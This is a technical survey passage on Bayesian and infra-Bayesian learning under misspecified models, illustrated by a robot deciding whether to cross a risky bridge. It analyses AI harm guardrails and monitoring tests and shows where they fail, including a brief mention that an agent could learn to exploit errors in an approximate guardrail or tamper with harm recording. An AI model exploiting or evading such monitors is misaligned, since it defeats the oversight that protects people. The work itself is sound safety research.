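According to *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017), Berk was the first to study the limiting behavior of a posterior when the model is wrong, in 1966. He proved that if a single member of the class is closest to the truth in KL divergence, the posterior converges to it. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) states the result for a finite list of hypotheses. Each hypothesis must have a finite KL divergence from the truth and a positive prior probability, and one must be strictly closest. The first condition matters because Bayes' rule immediately eliminates a hypothesis that gives zero probability to something that then happens. If every hypothesis gives that event zero probability, the posterior is undefined.

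For infinite classes, the posterior needs further conditions to concentrate near the closest point. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, prove that it does so if the prior puts enough probability around that point and the class is not too complex. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, give examples in which the usual condition, positive prior probability near the closest point, is not enough. All of these results assume independent observations from one fixed distribution, so they suggest, but do not prove, what happens to an agent whose actions change what it sees.

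A hypothesis is close to the truth in KL divergence when it predicts the agent's observations well, and those observations may have little to do with danger. *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (2013) observes that the posterior estimate of any quantity converges to its value under the best-fitting member of the class. Suppose the robot also passes ten independent traffic lights on each trip, each red half the time. Hypothesis A is right about the lights but puts $p$ at 0.01. Hypothesis B has the correct $p$, 0.10, but predicts a red light 60% of the time. A's KL divergence from the truth is 0.144 per trip, all from the bridge, while B's is 0.020 per light, or 0.204 per trip. After 100 trips the odds are about 390 to 1 in favor of A, and the robot crosses the bridge because B was slightly wrong about the traffic lights.

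By the same reasoning, a wrong class can be harmless if its best-fitting member is right about what matters. Kleijn and van der Vaart's results cover a Bayesian who fits a curve assuming normal noise. The posterior still converges to the right curve even if the noise isn't normal.

When two hypotheses are equally close to the truth, the posterior may never settle. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) describes a Bayesian with two equally bad hypotheses who has a real chance of becoming strongly convinced of one of them. The same happens to the robot if the true collapse rate is 0.149. After 100 crossings, it is more than 95% sure of either 0.01 or 0.5 unless exactly 15 crossings ended in a collapse, which has about an 11% chance of happening. In nearly half of cases it is sure of 0.01 and crosses, for an average reward of −0.64.

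According to the same work, a misspecified posterior is in general guaranteed to concentrate as fast as a correct one only if the class is closed under mixtures. For the robot, a mixture would be a rule that before each crossing uses $p=0.5$ with some probability and $p=0.01$ otherwise. If the first probability is about 0.18, the overall collapse rate is 0.10. Adding all such mixtures gives the robot every $p$ from 0.01 to 0.5, so the class then contains the true rate. The original robot is unsure which of its two rates is right, but it is certain that one of them applies to every crossing, so its posterior gives no weight to mixtures.

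### Bounds on the probability of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses the same mathematics for a guardrail that blocks an action if it might be too likely to cause harm. The true probability of harm is unknown, so the guardrail looks for a plausible hypothesis under which harm is likely and uses that hypothesis's probability of harm as an upper bound.

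One version of the bound applies to independent observations from a fixed distribution. It uses the hypothesis with the highest product of posterior probability and probability of harm. Given enough data, the true hypothesis has the highest posterior probability, so the selected hypothesis must assign harm a probability at least as high as the true one. That probability is therefore a valid upper bound. The proof does not establish how much data is enough.

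Another version of the guardrail allows any kind of data. It ranks the hypotheses by posterior probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined probability of itself and all those ranked above it. The bound is the highest probability of harm among the hypotheses it keeps. By the martingale argument, the truth's posterior probability stays above $\delta w$ forever with probability at least $1-\delta$. If it does and $\alpha<\delta w$, the guardrail always keeps the truth. For $w=0.001$ and 99% confidence, $\alpha$ has to be below $10^{-5}$.

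Both versions assume that $w$ is positive, and both fail for the robot whose hypotheses are $p=0.01$ and $p=0.5$. After 100 crossings and ten collapses, $p=0.5$ has a posterior probability of about $2\times10^{-10}$. Multiplying this by the probability of harm under $p=0.5$ gives $10^{-10}$, compared with 0.01 for $p=0.01$. The second version, with $\alpha=10^{-5}$, excludes $p=0.5$. Both give an upper bound of 0.01 on the probability of a collapse, a tenth of the true value. A guardrail that blocks crossings when this bound exceeds the break-even rate of 0.036 therefore allows the robot to cross.

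Bengio and colleagues briefly note that if the truth is not in the class, the hypotheses closest to it in KL divergence take its place in the convergence result. This keeps the convergence but loses the safety guarantee, because the alarming hypothesis then bounds the harm under the closest hypothesis, not the harm in the world. In their example, a fair coin is tossed, and the only hypotheses with positive prior probability are two coins with opposite biases of the same size. The log odds between them follow an unbiased random walk, so the posterior probability of each comes arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1 infinitely often.

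In their experiment, the true environment is one of the agent's hypotheses. The agent chooses among ten options, each with ten yes-or-no features. A hidden list of ten weights, each 0 or 1, determines the average reward of every option, and the agent starts with all 1,024 lists equally likely. If a reward exceeds a threshold, the option explodes and the episode ends. With $\alpha$ near 1, the guardrail rejected few options and the agent often triggered an explosion, while with $\alpha$ near 0 it rejected almost everything and the agent earned little. For options with a 50% chance of exploding, the guardrail usually underestimated that chance when $\alpha$ was large. The theoretical bound for 99% confidence requires $\alpha$ to be below about $10^{-5}$ here, so the guardrail can be unsafe at more convenient values even when the true environment is among the hypotheses.

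Bengio and colleagues also consider a fault in the recording of harm. Under one hypothesis the data show actual harm, and under another they show recorded harm. The relative probabilities of the two hypotheses stay the same while the recording works. If it fails, for example because the sensor that reports a bridge's collapse falls with the bridge, the data follow the second hypothesis and the first may quickly lose its probability. For a small enough $\alpha$, the guardrail very probably keeps both hypotheses until the first failure. If tampering with the recording counts as harm, the guardrail can then block the first attempt, much as the twin prevents a first crossing in the rain.

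### Is a class of all computable environments large enough?

To address the worry that the true environment is missing from the agent's hypotheses, Cohen and Hutter suggest using the class of all semicomputable environments, those whose probabilities a program can approximate ever more closely from below. This class is still countable, and they say it is large enough to make the assumption that it contains the true environment "innocuous". It includes every kind of bridge in this report, with hidden weather, wear, storms or falling debris, as long as some program could simulate it, so an engineer can't object that one of these hazards was left out.

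A drawback of the list is that the true environment's prior probability, $w$, can be very small. Under a common choice of prior, a hypothesis whose shortest program has $K$ bits gets a probability of about $2^{-K}$. If the true environment's shortest program has 1,000 bits and $c=0.01$, a 99% guarantee needs $1-\beta$ to be about $10^{-305}$.

*Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a forum post, describes a related Bayesian learner that imitates a person and asks for help when plausible hypotheses disagree. One commenter estimated the prior probability of the correct hypothesis about a person at less than $2^{-10^{14}}$, and described a case in which the number of questions grows as one over that probability. The case has $N$ hypotheses and $N$ decisions. Each false hypothesis causes one false alarm, and all the false hypotheses agree on a catastrophic action at one decision that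 nobody can identify in advance, so the learner has to ask every time.

The post's author replied that the case is far-fetched. Most hypotheses that start out more probable than the truth would have predicted different observations from the first day, so a modest amount of data rules them out. The important quantity is then the probability of the truth relative to the hypotheses that predict well until an error would do harm. The commenters disagreed about this ratio, and one gave significant probability to the harmful hypotheses being $2^{100}$ times as probable as the truth or more. The reply is convincing about the early stage, but it doesn't establish the size of $w$ afterwards, which the designer needs to set $\beta$.

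Computation is a more immediate obstacle. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that their agent is tractable only if the class is very simple, and hope that approximations will preserve the results in practice. But an approximation tends to lose the improbable hypotheses that provide the protection. With $w=0.001$ and $c=0.01$, the twin starts with a probability of $10^{-5}$. An agent that represents its beliefs by 1,000 random draws includes the twin about 1% of the time, and it would need some 460,000 draws to include it 99% of the time. Bengio and colleagues note that approximating their set of plausible hypotheses is much harder than approximating the posterior. They also worry that an agent could learn to find and exploit errors in an approximate guardrail.

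### An agent inside its own world

Even with unlimited computing power, the universal class excludes some environments. AIXI, Hutter's earlier idealised agent, maximises expected reward over all semicomputable environments. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that AIXI itself is not semicomputable. If its environment contains another AIXI, the true environment is outside the class, and any analysis that assumes otherwise no longer applies.

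Smaller classes have the same problem. Suppose the robot has 1,000 hypotheses, each a program that takes up to a second to simulate one step. The robot runs them all before deciding, which takes up to 17 minutes. Simulating a second robot of the same kind would generally take that long too, so a hypothesis that did so would exceed the one-second limit. If the two robots share a bridge that wears out with use, the collapse rate each one faces depends on the other's decisions, and neither has a hypothesis that predicts it correctly.

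Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, prove that a variant of AIXI that also predicts its own actions can fail in a very simple environment, where the reward is 1 if the last action was 1 and 0 if it was 0. For some sequence of actions, the probability the agent assigns to the whole run of correct rewards goes to zero. Under ordinary AIXI's beliefs, that probability would stay above a positive constant.

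The result is limited because an adversary chooses the actions, and the agent's own policy might never produce such a sequence. If the agent rescales its beliefs so that they add up to 1 at each step, it learns to predict every deterministic environment, even with adversarial actions. It is an open question whether the same holds for stochastic environments.

The forum post argues that this isn't a serious theoretical problem because the agent never needs a model of itself. If the walls of its computer don't break while it runs, a model of the world outside the computer, conditional on the walls holding, fits the data just as well as a model of everything. That model doesn't have to contain the agent. This works for a lone robot on a bridge, which knows its own actions and needs to predict only what follows, but not for the two robots, because the second agent is outside the first one's walls.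 It also fails if a predictor outside the walls runs a copy of the agent's program, as one might in Newcomb's problem.

Wyeth and Hutter favor a repair that enlarges the hypothesis class. They credit it to researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who gave both the agent and its hypotheses access to a "reflective oracle", an idealised device that answers questions about programs that themselves use the device. The agent is then no harder to compute than its hypotheses, so an environment that contains such agents can be in the class. A program can approximate one such oracle in the limit, but the agent remains computationally unbounded. Another variant, Self-AIXI, learns about its own policy as well as its environment. It requires an optimal policy to be among the policies it considers, which is the same kind of assumption as requiring the true environment to be in the class.

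Bengio and colleagues would rather require less of each hypothesis. They list as an open problem how to derive bounds from partial explanations, so that no single hypothesis has to describe the whole world correctly. A commenter on the forum post likewise expected that a tighter bound would require dropping the assumption that the truth is in the hypothesis class, and mentioned infra-Bayesianism, in which a hypothesis can be a set of environments.

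## Do sets of probabilities as hypotheses solve the problem?

Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning in which each hypothesis specifies some properties of the world and leaves the rest open. A hypothesis is the set of all environments with those properties, and the learner scores a policy by how well it does in the worst of them. The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy originated most of the ideas, and her co-author Alexander Appel wrote them up in 2020 under the name Diffractor.

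### Describing part of the world

The two robots that shared a bridge had no hypothesis that described their world exactly. Diffractor's *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* says that every real-world learner is in this position, because the world is harder to compute than the learner. A learner can still hope to find some property that is easy to compute, such as every other bit in a sequence being zero. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) quotes Kosoy's complaint that "Bayesian agents have a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity", since all their hypotheses have low complexity.

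A partial hypothesis can avoid the problem with the traffic lights in the previous section, where the robot rejected a hypothesis with the correct collapse rate because it was slightly wrong about the lights. Suppose the hypothesis is instead that the bridge collapses with probability at most 0.15 on each crossing, with no claim about the lights. Its set contains every way the lights could behave, so no sequence of reds and greens is evidence against it. The hypothesis is true if $p$ is always 0.10, and also if $p$ moves between 0 and 0.10 with weather that the robot can't see.

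A hypothesis can also leave probabilities unconstrained in conditions that nobody has studied. Suppose the robot has a rain sensor, one day in ten is wet, and its hypothesis is that $p$ is at most 0.02 on dry days and could be anything on wet ones. The worst case for a wet crossing is certain collapse, so the robot crosses on dry days and takes the long road on wet ones. It averages at least $0.9\times0.78+0.1\times0.6\approx0.76$ without needing to know that $p$ is 0.10 on wet days.

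Gelb gives an example with bets. Omega, an imaginary opponent who predicts people well, asks one of two yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have the answer yes or no. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. A Bayesian who thinks that Omega's choice of question is unrelated to his answers expects to gain 5 cents a bet. But he would get both questions right only a quarter of the time, so Omega can make him lose three bets in four by choosing a question he would get wrong, and he loses 47.5 cents a bet on average. An infra-Bayesian can hold a hypothesis that fixes the odds of each answer and allows any rule for choosing the question. Every way of betting then has a negative expected payoff in the worst case, so she declines to bet.

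### Averaging and taking the worst

The value of a quantity $f$ under a set of distributions $\Psi$ is its lower expectation,

$$\underline{\mathbb E}_\Psi[f]=\min_{\mu\in\Psi}\mathbb E_\mu[f].$$

The idea of using sets of probabilities as hypotheses comes from imprecise probability, an older field that represents a belief by a set of distributions instead of one. A credal set is a closed, convex set of distributions, so it contains every mixture of its members. With a single hypothesis, the lower expectation of the return is the worst-case score $L(\pi)$ of a robust MDP.

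The difference appears when there are several hypotheses $\mathcal U_1,\mathcal U_2,\ldots$, because a learner can combine them in two ways:

$$\sum_i w_i\min_{P\in\mathcal U_i}V(\pi,P)\qquad\text{or}\qquad\min_i\,\min_{P\in\mathcal U_i}V(\pi,P).$$

The formula on the left averages over the hypotheses with prior weights $w_i$, and the adversary chooses only within each hypothesis. The formula on the right has no weights, and the adversary also chooses the hypothesis. It is for Knightian uncertainty, where the learner can't sensibly assign probabilities.

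Suppose the bridge is either sound, with $p$ at most 0.03, or damaged, with $p$ between 0.05 and 0.15. The shortcut's worst-case score is 0.67 if the bridge is sound and −0.65 if it is damaged. A robot that averages these two scores crosses if it gives "damaged" a weight below about 5%. A robot that takes the lower of the two stays on the long road.

The agent Aryal and colleagues presented in 2026 can nest the two operations. If every hypothesis contains a single distribution and the agent only averages, it is an ordinary Bayesian agent. In four simple two-armed bandits (repeated choices between two options with uncertain rewards), it made exactly the same choices as a Bayesian agent.

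Another test let the chance of a reward change at every step, within 0.3 to 0.7 for one arm and 0.4 to 0.8 for the other. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees a chance of at least 0.4. It doesn't switch even if the first arm keeps giving more reward, since an adversary could lower that arm's chance once the agent switches. The Bayesian agents in this test did worse in the worst case, but each started out certain of one combination of the extreme probabilities. A Bayesian with a uniform prior would have chosen the same arm as the infra-Bayesian agent.

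### Keeping to a plan

A learner that plans for the worst case can undermine its own plan when it updates. The robot set out to cross two bridges whose collapse probabilities added up to at most 0.03. After crossing the first, it recalculated and took the side road worth 0.7 instead, which lowered its guarantee from 0.67 to 0.38.

The infra-Bayesian update avoids this by keeping track of the reward each environment would have given on the paths that didn't happen. It represents each environment as a distribution $\mu$ with a scale $\lambda$ and an offset $b$, and values a return $f$ at $\lambda\,\mathbb E_\mu[f]+b$. After an observation, it multiplies the scale by the probability of that observation and adds to the offset the expected reward from outcomes the observation ruled out. Rescaling then puts the values back on a common scale without changing which policy is best.

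In this example, an environment with collapse probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ has a scale of $1-p_1$ and an offset of $-10p_1$ once the first bridge has held. The two options are now worth

$$\underbrace{(1-p_1)(1-11p_2)-10p_1}_{\text{second bridge}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\underbrace{0.7\,(1-p_1)-10p_1}_{\text{side road}}.$$

Their worst cases are 0.67 and 0.38, the same as before the trip, so the robot keeps to its plan. The theory shifts rewards so that they are never negative, which doesn't affect the comparison. Diffractor makes the same point with a coin game, in which the right move after heads depends on what the agent would have earned after tails. When each hypothesis is a single environment and the agent averages over them, the rule reduces to Bayes' rule.

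### Regret bounds for partial models

These rules tell a learner how to use partial hypotheses. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) studies whether it can learn which ones are true. In each round, the learner chooses an action $a$ and sees an observation $o$, which together give a known reward between 0 and 1. A model $M$ assigns to each action a credal set $M(a)$ of distributions over observations. An action can be a whole policy for an episode, so the setting includes robust MDPs.

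The environment is consistent with $M$ if, after every history and for every action $a$, the distribution of the next observation lies in $M(a)$. This distribution may change from round to round or depend on the learner's past choices. Instead of realizability, Appel and Kosoy assume that the environment is consistent with at least one model in the class. It may be consistent with several.

The regret against a true model compares the learner's reward over $T$ rounds with the best reward that the model guarantees:

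$$\mathrm{REG}(M,T)=\max_{\text{environments consistent with }M}\Big(T\max_a\min_{\mu\in M(a)}\mathbb E_\mu[r]-\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^T r_t\Big]\Big).$$

Suppose the robot's class contains the models "$p$ is at most 0.03" and "$p$ is at most 0.15", both with the long road at 0.6. If the bridge's $p$ never exceeds 0.03, both models are true, and a learner with low regret averages close to 0.67 or more. If $p$ is 0.10, only the wider model is true, and the learner has to average close to 0.6. Appel and Kosoy don't compare the learner with the best action in hindsight, because earlier work found robust MDPs where that regret grows exponentially with the length of an episode.

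Their bound is

$$\mathrm{REG}(M,T)\;\le\;2T\,\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon+\alpha+2T\delta,\qquad\varepsilon=\sqrt{\beta/T}.$$

- $\beta$ limits the total distance between the learner's predictions and the sets of a true model.
- $\alpha$ limits the total amount by which the learner overestimates its reward.
- $\delta$ is the probability that one of these limits fails.
- $\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon$, the decision-estimation coefficient, is roughly the regret that the learner can't avoid against models that nearly match its predictions, to within $\varepsilon$.

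The limit $\alpha$ is necessary because a prediction can be consistent with a true model and still be too high. For example, if the model implies that an action's reward is at least 0.7 and the actual reward is 0.8, a prediction of 0.9 is still in the model's set.

The predictions come from a simulated betting market. Each model has a bettor that bets against the market's odds only when they fall outside the model's set. Another bettor wins whenever the market overestimates the reward. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever the outcome. A true model's bettor profits from the market's errors but cannot own more than the total wealth, so the errors must stay small. For a class of $|\mathcal H|$ models, this gives $\beta\le\ln(2|\mathcal H|/\delta)$, and $\alpha$ grows only as $\sqrt T$.

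With 1,000 models, a million rounds and $\delta=0.001$, $\beta$ is about 14.5. In a problem where $\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon$ equals $\varepsilon$, the total regret is at most about 15,000, or 0.015 per round. On the robot's scale, where rewards span 11 units, that is 0.165 per trip. A bridge with $p=0.03$ beats the long road by only 0.07, so a million trips don't guarantee that the robot will learn to use the bridge. But the average regret goes to zero as the rounds accumulate, even though no model describes the environment completely, whereas the loss per step in the simulation lemma stays the same however long the learner runs.

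For infinite classes, Appel and Kosoy cover the class with finitely many models and widen each one's sets by a small distance, so that every model in the class is contained in a nearby widened model. The widening adds a term to $\beta$ that grows with that distance.

They apply the theory to two cases. In robust linear bandits, where linear equations define the sets, regret grows in proportion to $\sqrt T$ and to the dimension of the class. An earlier bound in *Linear Infra-Bayesian Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) grew with the square of the dimension. In robust MDPs with $S$ states, $A$ actions, episodes of $H$ steps and suitably scaled rewards, regret over $T$ episodes is at most of order $\sqrt{H^2S^3AT}$, up to logarithmic factors. For 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound on average regret falls below 0.1 after about 40 million episodes. The algorithm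 is not computationally efficient, and nobody knows whether an efficient one can match the $\sqrt T$ rate in this setting.

### The trap bandit

Aryal and colleagues tested their agent on a bandit with a possible trap. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, but not in a safe one, each pull of the 0.7 arm also has a small chance of losing 1,000.

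All the agents knew these rules. The Bayesian agents gave the risky world a prior probability, while the infra-Bayesian agent took the worst case over safe and risky worlds and averaged only over which arm was better. The table shows the Bayesian agents that always chose the arm with the highest expected reward.

| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
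| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.040 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 99% risky | 0.040 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 1% risky | 0.650 | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0 | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior 1% risky | 0.015 | 0.4 |

The figures fit runs of 100 pulls and a 1% chance of catastrophe per pull of the trapped arm. Each pull of that arm then adds 9.6 regret on average, so the infra-Bayesian agent pulled it once in a typical risky run. After that it knew which arm normally gave more reward and avoided it. In a safe world the same policy pulls the worse arm 99 times out of 100, for a total regret of 39.6.

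On these figures, a Bayesian that knows which arm is better avoids that arm once it gives the risky world a probability above 4%, because $0.7-10\times0.04=0.3$. The 1% prior is below even this low threshold. By the same calculation, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution raises average reward only if more than about 4% of worlds are risky.

Every agent's hypothesis class included the risky worlds, so the experiment tests the effect of wrong prior weights, not of a missing environment. If the trap were on the worse arm, which none of the hypotheses allows, the infra-Bayesian agent would choose that arm and average −9.7 per pull, while the Bayesian agent with the bad prior would choose the other arm and avoid the trap. Aryal and colleagues describe their agent as a proof of concept for small problems without states, and its regret still grows in proportion to the number of steps.

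### What the learner still has to get right

The obvious objection is that infra-Bayesianism only weakens the requirement that the class contain a true model. Some model still has to be true, and it also has to be useful. The model "anything can happen on either road" is true in every world, so adding it to the class trivially satisfies Appel and Kosoy's assumption. But the best return it guarantees is −10, so the bound is vacuous if this is the only true model in the class.

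The reply is that a partial description is much easier to get right than a complete one. Appel and Kosoy give the example of a household robot. A model can combine fixed probabilities, which describe the robot's own movements and the objects it handles fairly well, with a set of probabilities for the people around it. Only a set can describe the people, because their behavior may depend on what the robot did before.

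A commenter on Gelb's post doubted that complete descriptions are always out of reach. They gave a problem where a learner can identify the right hypothesis by asking one well-chosen question, even though it could never compute that hypothesis's predictions in general. The reply was that such cases are contrived, and that no agent could learn in practice a class broad enough to contain an exact description of the universe. That seems right for agents in the open world, but the failure of complete models doesn't guarantee that a useful partial model will be available.

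The reply removes some of the difficulty for the robot, which no longer needs to be right about traffic lights, the causes of wear or the weather on other days. But a model can justify crossing only if it limits $p$ to less than 0.036 on that trip, and the dry-weather records, the altered file and the hidden weather each kept the robot from learning whether $p$ is that low. An online learner can find out by crossing, which a learner with a fixed dataset can't do.

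The limit also has to hold in every round. One flood that raises $p$ to 0.5 for a day makes the model "$p$ is at most 0.15" false, and the theorem then gives no bound against that model, although the damage may be small. If a collapse permanently disabled the robot, every model that guarantees a good return in later rounds would also be false. The theory therefore suits tasks where the robot can start again after a failure.

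The designer also needs a way to construct the sets. *Credal Learning Theory* (2024) proposes inferring them from several training sets, each from a different source, and derives error bounds for learning with such sets. The robot's designer could use records from several towns to see how much the collapse rate varies. But if all the records came from dry months, a set inferred from them alone could still leave out the wet bridge.

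## Can the agent detect that none of its models fits?

If the designer's set leaves out the wet bridge, the robot might still notice the mistake once it starts crossing. Updating its beliefs does not test whether any of its models fits, so it needs a separate test. That test relies on collapses as evidence, so the robot has usually suffered them by the time the test raises an alarm.

### Why Bayes' rule raises no alarm

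After each observation, a Bayesian learner multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis assigned to the observation, then divides all the weights by their total so that they sum to one. The total is small when every hypothesis predicted badly, but dividing by it removes that information from the weights.

The robot that considered only $p=0.01$ and $p=0.5$ was almost certain that $p=0.01$ after ten collapses in 100 crossings. It could have detected the problem by adding the negative logarithms of the probabilities it gave to each outcome. If $p$ really were 0.01, the sum after 100 crossings would average 5.6. With ten collapses it is about 47.

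*Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010) argues that Bayesian models need non-Bayesian checks because statistical models are always false in practice.

### Predictive checks

One such check is to simulate data from the fitted model and compare them with the real data. *Robust Inference and Model Criticism Using Bagged Posteriors* (2019) distinguishes prior predictive checks, which simulate from the learner's beliefs before it saw the data, from posterior predictive checks, which use its updated beliefs. The robot's updated belief is that $p=0.01$. Simulated records of 100 crossings would almost never contain ten collapses, as the real record does, so the model clearly fails the check.

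A posterior check can pass when it shouldn't, because it tests the model on the same data used to fit it. Suppose the robot allows any constant collapse probability $p$ per trip, makes ten trips a day and can't see that one day in ten is wet. After 1,000 days it has seen about 100 collapses and estimates $p$ at 0.01. Simulated records will also contain about 100 collapses, because the robot fitted $p$ to that number. Collapses cluster on wet days, so a check that counts back-to-back collapses on the same day would find about 9 in the real record and 0.9 in the simulated ones, but the designer has to think of that check in advance.

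Checking repeatedly causes another problem, because a test's 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single look at the data. If the robot runs the test after every crossing, it will almost certainly get a false alarm eventually, even if its model is right.

### Betting against the model

*Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) describes a test that stays valid however many times the data are checked. A gambler starts with 1 and bets against the uncertainty set $\mathcal U$. Before each observation, the gambler chooses a payoff $S_t$ that is never negative and averages at most 1 under every environment in $\mathcal U$. The gambler bets all the money each time, so the wealth after $t$ rounds is $W_t=S_1S_2\cdots S_t$. If the true environment is in the set, no strategy makes money on average, so a large $W_t$ is evidence against the whole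 set.

Ville's inequality gives the false-alarm rate:

$$\Pr\big[\,W_t\ge 1/\alpha\ \text{ at any time } t\,\big]\;\le\;\alpha\qquad\text{if } P^*\in\mathcal U.$$

Cohen and Hutter's safety proof relies on this bound on positive martingales. If the robot raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 20, the chance that it ever raises a false alarm is at most 5%, however often it checks and whenever it stops. The same holds for an e-process, a broader running score that, for each environment in the set, never exceeds the wealth of some such gambler. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) describes using e-processes to monitor a deployed classifier.

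For the robot, the set says that $p$ is at most 0.03 on every crossing. If the truth is 0.10, the bet that makes wealth grow fastest is the ratio of the two probabilities of whatever happens:

$$S=\frac{0.10}{0.03}\approx3.33\ \text{ after a collapse},\qquad S=\frac{0.90}{0.97}\approx0.93\ \text{ after a safe crossing}.$$

At $p=0.03$ this averages exactly 1, and at any smaller $p$ it averages less, so the bet is allowed. At $p=0.10$ the logarithm of the wealth grows by

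$$0.1\ln\frac{0.10}{0.03}+0.9\ln\frac{0.90}{0.97}\approx0.053$$

per crossing on average. (The unit is the nat, since the logarithm is natural.) Evidence of 20 to 1 is $\ln 20\approx3.0$ nats, so it takes about 57 crossings, with between five and six collapses. Three collapses in the first 11 crossings would also be enough, and so would six in the first 62. The average wait is somewhat longer, about 65, because the wealth can pass 20 only at a collapse and usually overshoots.

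The table compares different true values of $p$, ignoring the overshoot. The last column is the robot's loss before the alarm, relative to taking the long road.

| True $p$ | Growth per crossing | Crossings to 20 to 1 | Collapses by then | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.006 | 521 | 26 | 78 |
| 0.10 | 0.053 | 57 | 5.7 | 40 |
| 0.20 | 0.225 | 13 | 2.7 | 24 |

A bridge that is only slightly too dangerous does more total damage than a very dangerous one, because the robot takes much longer to find out.

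These figures are optimistic, since the best bet requires knowing the true $p$. If the gambler bets on 0.10 when $p$ is 0.05, each bet still pays slightly more than 1 on average, but the logarithm of the wealth falls by about 0.011 per crossing. The wealth therefore shrinks in the long run and will probably never reach 20. The usual remedy is to split the starting money over several values of $p$. An equal split over ten values reduces the wealth by at most a factor of ten, or 2.3 nats, which delays the alarm at $p=0.10$ by up to 43 crossings.

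Ville's bound is also a little loose. For the robot's bet, the chance of ever raising a false alarm at $p=0.03$ is about 3%. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows how to use this slack to lower the threshold. In one version, the designer has to fix the monitoring period in advance, because the error rate may not hold beyond it.

### A bridge that goes bad late

A long good record makes the test slow to detect later deterioration. If $p$ is 0.01, the gambler's log wealth falls by an average of 0.062 nats per crossing, so 1,000 crossings lower the wealth by a factor of about $e^{62}$. If the bridge then deteriorates and $p$ rises to 0.10, the robot needs about 1,230 more crossings to recover those 62 nats and gain another 3.

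A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, solves this by resetting the wealth to 1 whenever it falls below 1. After the change the robot waits 57 crossings or fewer, ignoring the overshoot, but it loses the lifetime guarantee. With a threshold of 20, false alarms are only guaranteed to be at least 20 crossings apart on average. To make the average gap at least 1,000 crossings, the designer has to raise the threshold to 1,000, which lengthens the wait to about 130 crossings.

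### A confidence set with nothing left in it

The same bets can test each hypothesis separately. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) keeps every value of a transition probability unless the evidence against it has exceeded $1/\delta$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true value remains no matter when the learner stops. If the learner applies this test to its own class $\mathcal M$ and rejects every member, then either $\mathcal M$ excludes the true environment or an event with probability at most $\delta$ has happened.

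In the example of the robot with the hypotheses 0.01 and 0.5, the gambler can spread the bets evenly over all values of $p$ from 0 to 1. After four collapses in 40 crossings, the record is about 38 times as probable under this mixture as under $p=0.01$, and about 290,000 times as probable as under $p=0.5$. With $\delta=0.05$, the robot rejects both hypotheses and detects that something is wrong, even though its posterior odds favor 0.01 by about 7,700 to 1.

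The set is most misleading just before it becomes empty, when it contains one wrong model and a pessimistic agent that treats a small set as a sign of knowledge is most confident. After two collapses in 20 crossings, the evidence is 263 to 1 against a collapse probability of 0.5 but only 3 to 1 against 0.01. The set then contains only 0.01, so the shortcut scores 0.89 and the robot crosses.

A class that contains every $p$ from 0 to 1 can't become empty, so an agent with a very broad class gets no warning that none of its models fits, but it also has less need of one.

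An error that doesn't matter can also trigger an alarm. The hypothesis with the correct collapse rate but a wrong rate for red lights loses about 0.2 nats per trip, so the best bet reaches 20 to 1 against it in about 15 trips. A designer can avoid such alarms by betting only on collapses, but the test then won't detect any other kind of error.

### Comparing the present with the past

Some tests check whether the order of the observations carries information, which requires no model of the bridge. Data are exchangeable if every ordering of them is equally probable, which is true of independent crossings with a constant collapse rate.

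The method gives each observation a strangeness score, then calculates the share of all observations so far, including the new one, that are at least as strange as the new one, breaking ties at random. This share is the conformal p-value (unrelated to the collapse probability $p$). If the data are exchangeable, these p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. A conformal test martingale, as *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) defines it, is the wealth of a gambler who bets against that even spread, so Ville's inequality applies again. After 100 crossings with one collapse, a new collapse gets a p-value below about 0.02, and several such values in a short time greatly increase the gambler's wealth.

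A test of this kind can detect a change, but not a mistake that was there from the beginning. If $p$ is 0.10 from the first recorded crossing, collapses are never unusual and the test raises no alarm. In the classifier simulations of *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021), the martingales did not grow when a harmful shift was present from the start. Detection improved when some normal data came first, but a large fraction of the runs still missed the shift. The martingales also didn't separate harmful shifts from harmless ones. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) shows that standard versions of these tests can be slow to detect a change, whether the designer limits the chance of any false alarm or sets a minimum average time between false alarms.

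The choice of score can hide even a large change. In *Conformal Blindness*, Hallberg Szabadváry (2026) simulated pairs of correlated numbers $(x,y)$ and scored each pair by how probable $y$ was given $x$. When the averages moved from (0, 0) to (2, 2), the gambler's wealth passed $10^{255}$. When they moved much farther, to (20, 10), the wealth did not grow at all, because the relation between $x$ and $y$ stayed the same. No gambler using those p-values could have done better. The predictions of $y$ also remained valid, so missing the change did no harm to someone who only wanted forecasts.

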